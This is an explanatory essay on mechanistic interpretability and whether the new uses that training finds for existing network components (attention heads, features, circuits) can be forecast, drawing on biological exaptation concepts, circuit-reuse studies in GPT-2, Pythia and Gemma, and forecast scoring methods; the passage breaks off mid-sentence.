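# Can we predict when AI systems put learned components to new uses?

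## What repurposing is, and what it would mean to predict it

In a neural network, repurposing means that a part which training shaped for one function comes to serve a different one. For example, when further training leads a language model to backtrack, or break off a line of reasoning and try another, the behaviour seems to rest partly on an internal signal that the model already carried before that training. Developers design the training process rather than the network's individual parts, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A part can therefore take on a use that the developers neither sought nor foresaw, and such a use counts as unintended. How far anyone could have foreseen it depends on what training puts into a network.

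### What training leaves inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The only objective of pretraining, the long initial phase of training, is to lower the network's average loss over an enormous body of real text. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 1.

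Gradient descent is the method used to lower the loss L. For each of the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, it computes whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower L. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. Many such steps produce a base model. Developers often save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific set of data, or with a different objective, such as a reward for correct answers.

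Training produces organised structure, although that formula has no term for separate parts of the network. The loss depends only on the output, and each weight moves in whatever direction reduces the loss. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads, for instance, connect a word to whatever followed its previous occurrence, which helps the network continue a repeated phrase. Each layer passes the next a long list of numbers for each position, called the activations. A feature is a direction in the space of those activations that stands for a concept or property. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. "Component" here means anything in the network that researchers can study separately, including heads, features and circuits.

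The boundaries between components are less clear than these definitions suggest. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues say that attention heads have the same problem, and that the field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. This poses a serious risk for any claim of repurposing, because a head that had two functions from the start will look repurposed to a researcher who knew about only one of them.

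### How researchers find out what a component does

The bluntest method is ablation, which means switching the component off and seeing what the model loses. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual ways to do this: replacing the component's activation with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its activation on another input.

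Borrowing an activation from another input in this way is called activation patching, and it can show which information a component carries. Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound classifier on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and stored the activations. They then ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced one activation in the first block with the stored one. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap worked in the second and third blocks but failed in later ones, which places the decisive information early in the network.

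A single ablation rarely shows what a component is for, because damage to almost any important part will hurt almost any task. Neuroscientists studying brain injuries faced this problem long ago and addressed it by looking for double dissociations, in which damage to part A impairs task X but spares task Y, while damage to part B impairs Y but spares X. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) extends this method to AI.

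A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Because a probe detects only correlation, its success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to see whether a behaviour appears.

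A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates each activation x as a combination of a few features from a long list of candidates. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction and h holds the strengths of the candidates; the second term keeps most of those strengths at zero. The reconstructions lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million candidates into GPT-4, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chats have one. This makes forecasting harder, because a list built from existing text may lack the component that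 matters later.

### The biologists' vocabulary

Evolutionary biologists faced the same confusion between what a part does now and why it exists, and AI researchers have borrowed their terms for it. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that "adaptation" had come to mean both a trait that natural selection built for its present role and any trait that is useful now, however it arose. They kept "adaptation" for the first meaning and coined "exaptation" for traits that evolved for another use, or for none, and were later co-opted. They called the present use of an adaptation its "function" and that of an exaptation its "effect".

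Their main example is the feather. On a common account, which they use as an illustration without vouching for it, feathers first evolved to keep an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and later the feathered arm was used for flight. The African black heron now also spreads its wings over shallow water and fishes in the shade. Each new use began with an existing structure, which selection then modified for that use, so a modern wing is a mixture of exaptation and later adaptation. The same should hold for a network component that goes through further training, because gradient descent will start adjusting it for a new use as soon as that use lowers the loss.

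Some traits had no function to begin with. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin called them spandrels, after the triangular spaces left when an architect puts a dome over arches. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defines them as necessary by-products of some other design decision. The genitals of female spotted hyenas may be an example. They look like the male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk concluded that the female organs had evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba thought it more likely that the organs began as a side effect of high levels of male hormones, which large and dominant females might have for other reasons, and were only later used in the ceremony. Hormone measurements published in 1979 found no difference between the sexes in this species, and much lower levels in the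 females of two related species that lack the trait.

The hyena case is a warning against concluding that training built a head for a particular use just because the head serves that use in the finished model. It also shows that calling something a by-product is a claim about its development and needs its own evidence, a point that *Consciousness at sea* takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd.

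Not all biologists accept the distinction. "Nothing was ever designed for what it is currently used for," the evolutionary biologist Greger Larson objected in Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist*. Others in the article complained that nobody can test claims about selection pressures in the remote past. This second complaint has less force for neural networks, because where checkpoints survive, researchers can go back to the network before the new use appeared and ablate its components. A component's function can then be defined fairly precisely as the contribution to lowering the loss that explains why gradient descent built or kept it.

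### What does not count as repurposing

A component that responds to new inputs may still be performing its old function. To tell this apart from a new function, we have to look at both what the component responds to and how it affects the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls these the receptive field and the projective field, two terms from neuroscience. If the receptive field has widened but the component still makes the same kind of contribution downstream, its function has not changed.

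Repurposing is hard to establish in practice. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) describes a recent experiment by an independent researcher, who took six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model pretrained on text, and kept their weights fixed. Bektursun trained only a small interface around them to handle tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Bektursun calls a head "exapted" if it ranks among the top 38 of the 192 heads at copying matching words in English and is also one of the two heads whose ablation does the most harm on such a task. One exapted head scored 3.7 times the average on English copying, and switching it off raised the error on bit copying by 22 percentage points. But a word-copying head that helps to copy bits seems to be performing the same function on new inputs. Bektursun also tried patching, which inserts a head's activation from one run into another,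 but no single head's activation carried the bits over. Bektursun leaves open whether the heads compute the same thing in both settings, so the experiment is good evidence of reuse but does not establish repurposing as defined here.

The brain also has borderline cases. A region that responds to written words may have evolved to represent faces and objects. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how different sciences use the concept of representation, treats this as recycling for a new role. One could also say that the region still recognises shapes, and that letters are new shapes. Both descriptions seem defensible, and the choice between them depends on how finely one describes the function.

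Another mistake is to credit an old component with work that a new one does. Further training can build a component from scratch, and researchers cannot tell from the finished model alone whether it did. Bektursun ran a control for this on a simulated robot task with cubes. A pretrained layer with trained parts around it reached about 60% success, averaged over three training runs, one of which collapsed to zero. With random weights in that layer instead, success was about 1%, so the trained parts had not learned the skill on their own. In an ordinary fine-tuned model, where every weight may have changed, the best evidence comes from locating the same component before and after fine-tuning and ablating it each time. Ablating it before fine-tuning should damage the old function, and ablating it afterward should damage the new one.

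Repurposing can also mean that people find a new use for something. In *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020) apply the biological term "exaptation" to inventions and ideas. They give the example of the microwave oven, which was developed from radar parts, and cite an estimate that about 40% of drugs started out as something else. A company that uses a translation model to sort complaints is also repurposing it in this sense, though the components inside the model may all have kept the same roles.

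### What a forecast can be about

Prediction is among this field's central aims. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. Predicting repurposing can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in difficulty: predicting that some new use will appear, which component will serve it, or what the use will be. Forecasters may also have more or less information. The table gives an invented forecast for each combination of prediction type and amount of information.

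| Known to the forecaster | That a new use will appear | Which component will serve it | What the use will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A reward for correct answers will give some old component a new job | Almost nothing to go on, since the objective names no components | Checking for errors, because the reward pays for it |
| Data | New data that resemble the old will draw on old components | The component most active on the new data | A feature for bugs in code will come to mark gaps in proofs |
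| Checkpoints | A circuit has stopped lowering the loss but is still there | The head whose activity has begun to shift | The task towards which the head's effect is already drifting |
| Internals | Many features carry information that nothing downstream uses | The head whose ablation most harms the nearest existing task | The behaviour that appears faintly when researchers steer along a feature |

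The objective and the data are available before training starts, and checkpoints become available during training. The internals of a finished model can help forecast only what happens after that, in further training or in use.

It can be easy to predict that a system will have some unplanned ability. In work described by Quanta Magazine, Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner simulated 500 networks of chemical reactions, each produced by 5,000 random swaps, requiring only that the network could still support life on glucose. They then tested the networks on 49 other carbon sources. They found that 96% of the networks could use more than one carbon source, and the average network could use almost five. Larger networks had more of these extra abilities, but a carbon source's chemical similarity to glucose was a poor guide to whether a network could use it. We could therefore safely bet that the next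 such network will have some unplanned ability, but it would be harder to say which one. Gould and Vrba used the word "preaptation" for a trait that is fit for a later use which has not yet come about, and they held that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". If so, the process that builds a trait cannot anticipate its later uses, but an observer who knows the trait and its surroundings well enough might.

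For the middle column, Bektursun's experiment gives a first example of how a forecast can be informative and still miss. On each of the four simple tasks, the two heads whose ablation did the most damage came from a group of five. Four of those five were among the 38 best English copiers, when about one would be expected by chance. But on the robot task, within the single layer responsible for performance, better copiers tended to matter less. The copying score was useful for narrowing down the candidate heads, but no help in choosing among heads within that layer.

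The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody can list the possible uses of a thing in advance. If he is right, some of the forecasts in the last column will never be possible. Where a forecast is possible, its author has to write it down before looking at the results, and it has to be specific enough that the results could prove it wrong.

### How to score forecasts

Suppose a forecaster names five components and gives each a probability of taking on a new use during the next round of training, and two of them then take on new uses.

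| Component | Forecast | New use? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| E | 0.1 | no | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.70 divided by 5, or 0.14. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The natural comparison is a forecaster who knows only that two in five components change and predicts 0.4 every time. This forecaster would score 0.24.

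AUROC depends only on how the forecasts rank the components. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one component that changed and one that did not, in which the one that changed had the higher forecast. Ties count as half. There are six pairs here. A's forecast is higher than those of B, D and E, while C's is higher than those of D and E but lower than B's, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Halving every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged but worsens the Brier score to 0.205, because the probabilities become too low. A developer deciding which components to inspect first mainly needs AUROC, but one deciding whether the risk is 40% or 4% also needs the Brier score.

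Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that are correct, is misleading when the event is rare, and unintended new uses probably are rare among the many components of a large model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components take on new uses. A forecaster who always says "no" is right in 99% of cases but finds none of the 10. A second forecaster flags 30 components and catches 8 of the 10, with 22 false alarms and 2 misses. This forecast is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 97.6%.

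Rarity also distorts the other two scores, though less obviously. Predicting a 1% chance for every component earns a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent but requires knowing only the base rate. A method that catches 8 of the 10 repurposed components and flags only 5% of the other 990 can have a high AUROC. But that 5% is about 50 false alarms, so about six of every seven components it flags will not have been put to a new use.

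## One component, several tasks

Predicting which component will serve a new use is much easier if networks share components between tasks. If each task had its own circuit, with no shared components, mapping one circuit would not help a researcher understand the next. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) was an early test of whether networks share components. It compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, uses for two tasks with little in common on the surface.

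### Two circuits with mostly the same heads

The first task is indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Matthew and Robert are having fun at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Matthew". Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found the same steps in GPT-2 Medium:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
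2. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "Robert".
3. Mover heads copy whatever name they attend to into the prediction. Because of the inhibition signal, that is mostly "Matthew".
4. A negative mover head attends to "Robert" and lowers its score directly.

In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt describes three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The circuit begins the same way, with heads that detect that "pencil" occurs in both the description and the question. Then "content gatherer" heads carry the identity of the object from the question to the end of the prompt. They steer the mover heads towards a word, unlike inhibition heads, which steer them away from one. The mover heads then copy "blue".

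Merullo and colleagues found these steps with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Swapping one head's activation normally changes everything that comes after it, so a researcher cannot tell whether the head affected the output directly or through other heads. Path patching holds the later components at their original values, except for the one under study. The researchers started with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and kept working backwards. In a separate test, they stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, and accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, roughly what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

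For each task, they then took the 2% of heads that mattered most at each stage. The two sets together contained 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head mattered only for names, and three content gatherers mattered only for colours. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share about two.

This is strong evidence of reuse, but it isn't repurposing as defined earlier, because a mover head that copies a name in one task and a colour in the other performs the same function in both.

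### A repair that tested the explanation

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours on the table, so its errors came from choosing the wrong one. The inhibition heads, which help the model choose among candidates in the names task, were active here too, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one. The negative mover head attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle.

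Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the answer key to direct the heads. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The mover heads, which the researchers did not alter directly, provide better evidence. In the names task, inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend. If the same connections work for colours, the mover heads should now attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. Their attention to wrong colours did fall, by 8.7% on average,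 and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This prediction about specific components came from a circuit mapped on a different task, and the result could have proved it wrong.

The prediction was about an intervention, though, not about whether further training would have recruited the idle heads. The researchers had also chosen Colored Objects partly because its solution already looked similar. They speculate that the model could not use its inhibition heads unaided because the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If the researchers are right, a deeper model with inhibition heads in later layers should do better.

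### Where the overlap runs out

Other tasks share far fewer components with the name and colour tasks. In one, the model is given a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and ended in "17", and has to continue with a number above 32. Most of the computation for this task takes place in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, whereas the circuits for names and colours consist almost entirely of attention heads. The few shared components are mainly induction heads.

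| Model | Comparison | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Names and colours, most important heads | 25 of 32 |
| GPT-2 Medium | "Greater than" circuit, with names | 3 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Medium | "Greater than" circuit, with colours | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Capital cities circuit, with both | 4 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Large | Names and colours, top ten heads for the output | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | Names and colours, top ten heads for the output | 0 of 10 |

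The capital cities result is more encouraging than its total suggests, because knowing a component's function helped to predict which part of the new task it would serve. The model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". Merullo and colleagues expected its mover heads to fetch the answer, because they do that in other tasks. Seven heads fetched it, and four of them were mover heads from the other two circuits. Early MLPs, which play little part in those circuits, did most of the remaining computation.

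The bottom two rows are a problem for forecasting, because current models are much larger than GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest that a larger network offers more routes, so two tasks are less likely to use the same heads. But in GPT-2 XL, they found that five of the ten heads that mattered most for names behaved the same way on colours, four as movers and one as a negative mover. In a larger model, we may therefore be able to forecast what kind of head a task will use but not which individual head.

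### The same task in different words

The circuit for names works by suppressing the repeated name, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In these prompts, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone, who should be Mary. The logit difference is ln(p/q), where p is the probability of the right name and q that of the wrong one. It fell from 3.48 on the original prompts to 2.12, but the right name still received about 89% of the two names' combined probability. A third mention of Mary lowered the logit difference to 1.23, or about 77%.

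Nainani and colleagues then ran the original circuit alone, ablating everything else. It scored 2.72 and 3.17 on the two new kinds of prompt, better than the whole model, so a forecaster who relied on the isolated circuit would have expected little or no decline. The circuit scored well because the ablation had unintentionally built the correct answer into it. In the original circuit, the only path into the duplicate-token heads starts from the second mention of John. With the other paths removed, the circuit could detect only John's repetition, so it suppressed John every time.

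When they mapped circuits for these prompts from scratch, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. The only additions were 10 connections for each extra mention of Mary. These circuits scored 1.62 and 0.97, reproducing the decline. The old circuit contained the right heads but was a misleading guide to the model's performance.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that traces a separate circuit for every prompt. Circuits for the same task varied substantially and clustered by prompt format. This is compatible with the result from Nainani and colleagues, because they averaged over many prompts to find the heads that matter overall, and individual prompts may combine those heads differently. A list of heads may therefore carry over to new wording more reliably than a map of their connections.

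### Using overlap to predict success

If a model solves a new version of a task by reusing an old circuit, the amount of reuse should predict how well it does. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They gave the models 2,000 sums such as 44 + 22, written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of the sums written in numerals but far fewer of those written in words.

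To find the circuits they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. They paired each prompt x with a version x′ in which plus and minus had changed places, and recorded the model's answers to both. The preference M measures how strongly the model favours its answer to x over its answer to x′. They scaled M so that it is 1 when the model reads x and 0 when it reads x′. The score of unit i, a single neuron in an MLP, is

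(aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) · ∂M/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the unit's activation and the derivative is taken on x′. This estimates how much M would rise if the unit took its value from the other prompt. A unit whose activation differs by 1.5 and whose derivative is 0.01 scores 0.015. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, and so needs no answer key.

The circuit for a format is the 1% of units with the highest average scores. De Varda and colleagues measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also computed a "loading" for each problem, the total score of the numeral circuit's units on that problem.

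| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness, across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English and numeral circuits have about a quarter of their units in common. Two random selections of 1% of the units would overlap by 0.005. The correlations across models are suggestive, but they come from only 13 models, and a generally better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

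The results for individual problems are harder to explain away because the comparison is between problems given to the same model. When the numeral circuit was hardly active, the model almost always got the worded problem wrong. When the circuit was active, the model did better but still often failed. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success, which makes sense if the shared circuit is necessary but not sufficient. They also patched real activations into the circuit to check the approximation. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was right more often on problems where the circuit had more effect.

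The circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama 3.1 8B, loading on a circuit derived from correctly solved numeral problems had a correlation of 0.38 with correctness in English. With a circuit derived from the problems the model got wrong, the correlation was −0.05.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is a simpler alternative to circuit loading for practical forecasting, and it also needs no answer key. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, and circuit loading for 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Loading still added information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as probes that the researchers had trained on 2,000 numeral problems. However, computing it requires running the model on the problem, so researchers can use it to flag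 a doubtful answer but not to predict beforehand which problems the model will get wrong.

The amount of overlap also depends on where researchers draw the boundary of a circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic in symbols, word problems and computer code. For all four basic operations, overlap was greatest when the circuits included only a small core of top-ranked neurons. It fell as the circuits grew to include lower-ranked neurons, which were more specific to one format. Overlap figures from studies that use different cutoffs, such as 1% and 2%, are therefore not directly comparable.

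### Addition without a plus sign

Some questions require addition even though they aren't written as arithmetic problems, such as which month comes six months after August. A person might count through the months one at a time or picture them in a circle. *a geometric calculator*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in a single pass through the network. The model represents the numbers as positions on circles.

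Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. They add up to 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Circles of other sizes can supply the rest of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a procedure of this kind, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a shape that combines circles with a straight line. Their interventions showed that the models rely heavily on the helix for addition and subtraction. The models also use it in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

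The month question is an example of a use that someone could have predicted without predicting how it would work. Calendar questions require addition, so it was reasonable to expect the adding components to be involved. The intermediate step of computing 14 was harder to foresee. The components still add, so the new part is the conversion of months into numbers and back.

Models also share components between languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Haiku model has features specific to one language, often near the input and output, and more abstract features in the middle layers that work across languages. The researchers could swap the operation from finding an antonym to finding a synonym, and the swap took effect at about the same strength in each language they tried. A review of the paper points out that Haiku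 had more of these shared features than smaller models did. Merullo and colleagues found less sharing of individual heads in larger models, which suggests that features may be a better unit than heads for forecasting reuse as models grow.

### Choosing the heads before seeing the task

Most of this work maps two circuits and then compares them. A stricter test is to select heads using one task and then check whether those same heads matter on another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, October 2026) applies this test to Pythia-410M, another small language model. The paper builds on the studies of names and sums.

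Li and colleagues' first task is almost meaningless. The prompt contains 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, followed by a run of As, and the model has to choose between two words such as "yes" and "no". Neither is correct, but the proportion of Bs affects which one the model prefers. The researchers looked for a small set of heads responsible for this effect. They favoured heads whose ablation removed the effect and whose activations reproduced it when patched in from prompts with a different proportion.

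The second task gives the model sixteen reports about, for example, whether an item is open or closed, and asks whether more of them support one state than the other. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both count for open, and the researchers balanced the wording so that counting the words "open" and "closed" would not give the answer. The model was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the letters lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. Ablating eight heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points, so the heads chosen using the letters had roughly half the effect of those chosen using the reports.

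These heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may only help to write "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Another result suggests that the answer words matter. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the letter effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". A new set of heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" reached 64%. If the first set only tracked the proportion of letters, it should have accounted for more than 38%.

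### Text-trained heads on tasks without text

The strongest claims about reuse concern networks whose weights stay fixed while the task changes completely. In *Pretrained transformers as universal computation engines* (2022), Kevin Lu and colleagues proposed that a mostly frozen GPT-2 could match a fully fine-tuned one on classification tasks unrelated to language. Critics then tried a wider range of learning rates and narrowed the claim. Bektursun, whose experiments with frozen layers of Gemma 4 31B were discussed earlier, returned to the idea in May 2026 with a much larger model and tried to identify the attention heads responsible.

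The method compares each head's score for copying English words with how much ablating that head hurts performance on tasks without language. The copying scores come from 95 English sentences, and the 38 heads out of 192 that scored above 1.5 times the average are the top copiers. The four tasks without language use strings of symbols: copying bits, recalling paired items, adding binary numbers, and applying a simple rule that updates each bit from its neighbours.

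Four of the five heads that mattered most on these tasks were top copiers, as noted earlier. If those four were a random draw from the 192, the probability that all of them would be among the 38 best copiers is

C(38,4) / C(192,4) = 73,815 / 54,870,480 ≈ 0.0013,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is about 1 in 740. The calculation is too generous, however, because it leaves out the fifth head, which ranked 114th at copying. The probability that at least four out of five would pass by chance is 0.006. Bektursun also ran a stricter test that shuffled the copying scores 10,000 times and allowed for a choice among three text measures and three thresholds. This gave 0.013, but it still left out the fifth head. Luck remains an unlikely explanation, though the case is weaker than the first figure implies.

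In the simulated robot task with cubes, one trained agent succeeded in 63.3% of 30 attempts with all its heads working. Switching off one of the four heads, number 28 in layer 26, reduced this to 10.0%. Switching off a head in the same layer with a low copying score reduced it to 46.7%, so the drop was 3.2 times as large for head 28. Bektursun then trained agents from five random starting points and repeated the comparison. Switching off head 28 caused the larger drop in all five, but the average ratio was only 1.8, and 3.2 was the highest. Switching off heads with similarly large output weights did almost as much damage, which suggests that the size of head 28's output weights explains part of the effect.

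Bektursun reports the failures in detail, and they limit what anyone could forecast with this method. Training on the cube task was very unstable. One of the three original runs collapsed, and the other two peaked at 96% and 88% success. The average over all three is below the 74% that a published method achieves without Gemma.

Some of the best results did not involve the four heads. Layer 24, which contains none of them, reached 97.3% by itself on a second manipulation task, compared with a published 93%. A version with random weights reached 86.9%, so pretraining may have contributed less there than the 97.3% suggests. A simulated walking robot also slightly outperformed a published method, and switching off the four heads hurt its performance no more than switching off control heads. Bektursun attributes the walking result to layer 24 as well, but removing that layer from the six layers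 raised the score from 76.2 to 77.8, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The cube agents used layer 26, where heads with higher copying scores tended to matter less. The rank correlation across the layer's 32 heads was 0.37. Bektursun then tried to predict the damage from the copying score and three other properties of each head, including the size of its output weights. Together, the four explained only 15% of the variation.

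The four heads could not do the symbol tasks on their own either. When Bektursun kept them and switched off the other 188, the error was between 48% and 50% on every task, about the same as guessing and no better than keeping four random heads. Switching off only these four raised the error on bit copying from 22% to 43%, but raised the error on recalling pairs only from 5% to 7%. Other heads can evidently do much of the same work, so a forecast that names a particular head may fail even if it is right about the kind of head the task needs.

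It is also unclear how new these tasks were to the model. Bektursun says that Gemma 4 learned only from text, but the Google document cited for the model describes it as "multimodal" in its title. If its training included images, the frozen layers may already have been trained on something closer to a robot's surroundings. All the experiments use the same model, and no one else has yet reported repeating them.

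On other tasks pretraining gave no advantage. A small transformer trained from scratch made about a third as many errors as the frozen layers at copying bits, and its error rate at matching nested brackets was 25 times lower than theirs. However, it could not learn to recall long lists of pairs, which the frozen layers did well. Bektursun offers two explanations for the bracket result. The task may be easy for a small model trained on it directly, or learning from ordinary prose may have made the frozen layers worse at keeping track of brackets.

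## How further training gives an old component a new job

In a finished network, a component that serves two tasks usually does the same thing in both, but training can also change what a component does. Pretraining is a good place to look for such changes because researchers can follow a single attention head across checkpoints.

### From copying words to encoding tasks

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared, play a major role in this ability. But "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot get it by copying.

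Todd, Li and colleagues found heads better suited to this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). These heads' activations encode the task, such as naming a country's capital. Summing their average outputs gives a "function vector", and adding that vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored heads on both functions over the course of training, using published checkpoints of seven Pythia models. For the induction score, the researchers showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended, during the repeat, to the earlier copy of the token that should come next. For the function-vector score, they gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated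 the task. They then replaced one head's activation with its average from correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with the highest function-vector scores had started out with induction scores comparable to those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

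The finished model relies on the new function. Ablating function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on tasks the model had to learn from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads with low function-vector scores reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads.

The evidence for the old function is weaker. An induction score measures where a head attends, not what it contributes, and Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint. Part of the old function may also survive. Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effects attend most to the answers in the examples, such as "Athens" after "Greece", much as induction heads do. Perhaps these heads still attend to what followed an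 earlier item, and training has mainly changed what they do with it.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Or the heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance a lot. But it does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

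Either way, a forecaster at step 1,000 would need to know what share of induction heads will become function-vector heads. We can't infer that share from the result this study emphasises, which is that many function-vector heads began as induction heads.

### Training without the copying stage

If induction heads are a necessary stage, preventing them from forming should delay or prevent function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the loss. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the calculation. After one "Harry Potter", for example, the model gained nothing from predicting "Potter" after "Harry" again. The loss became

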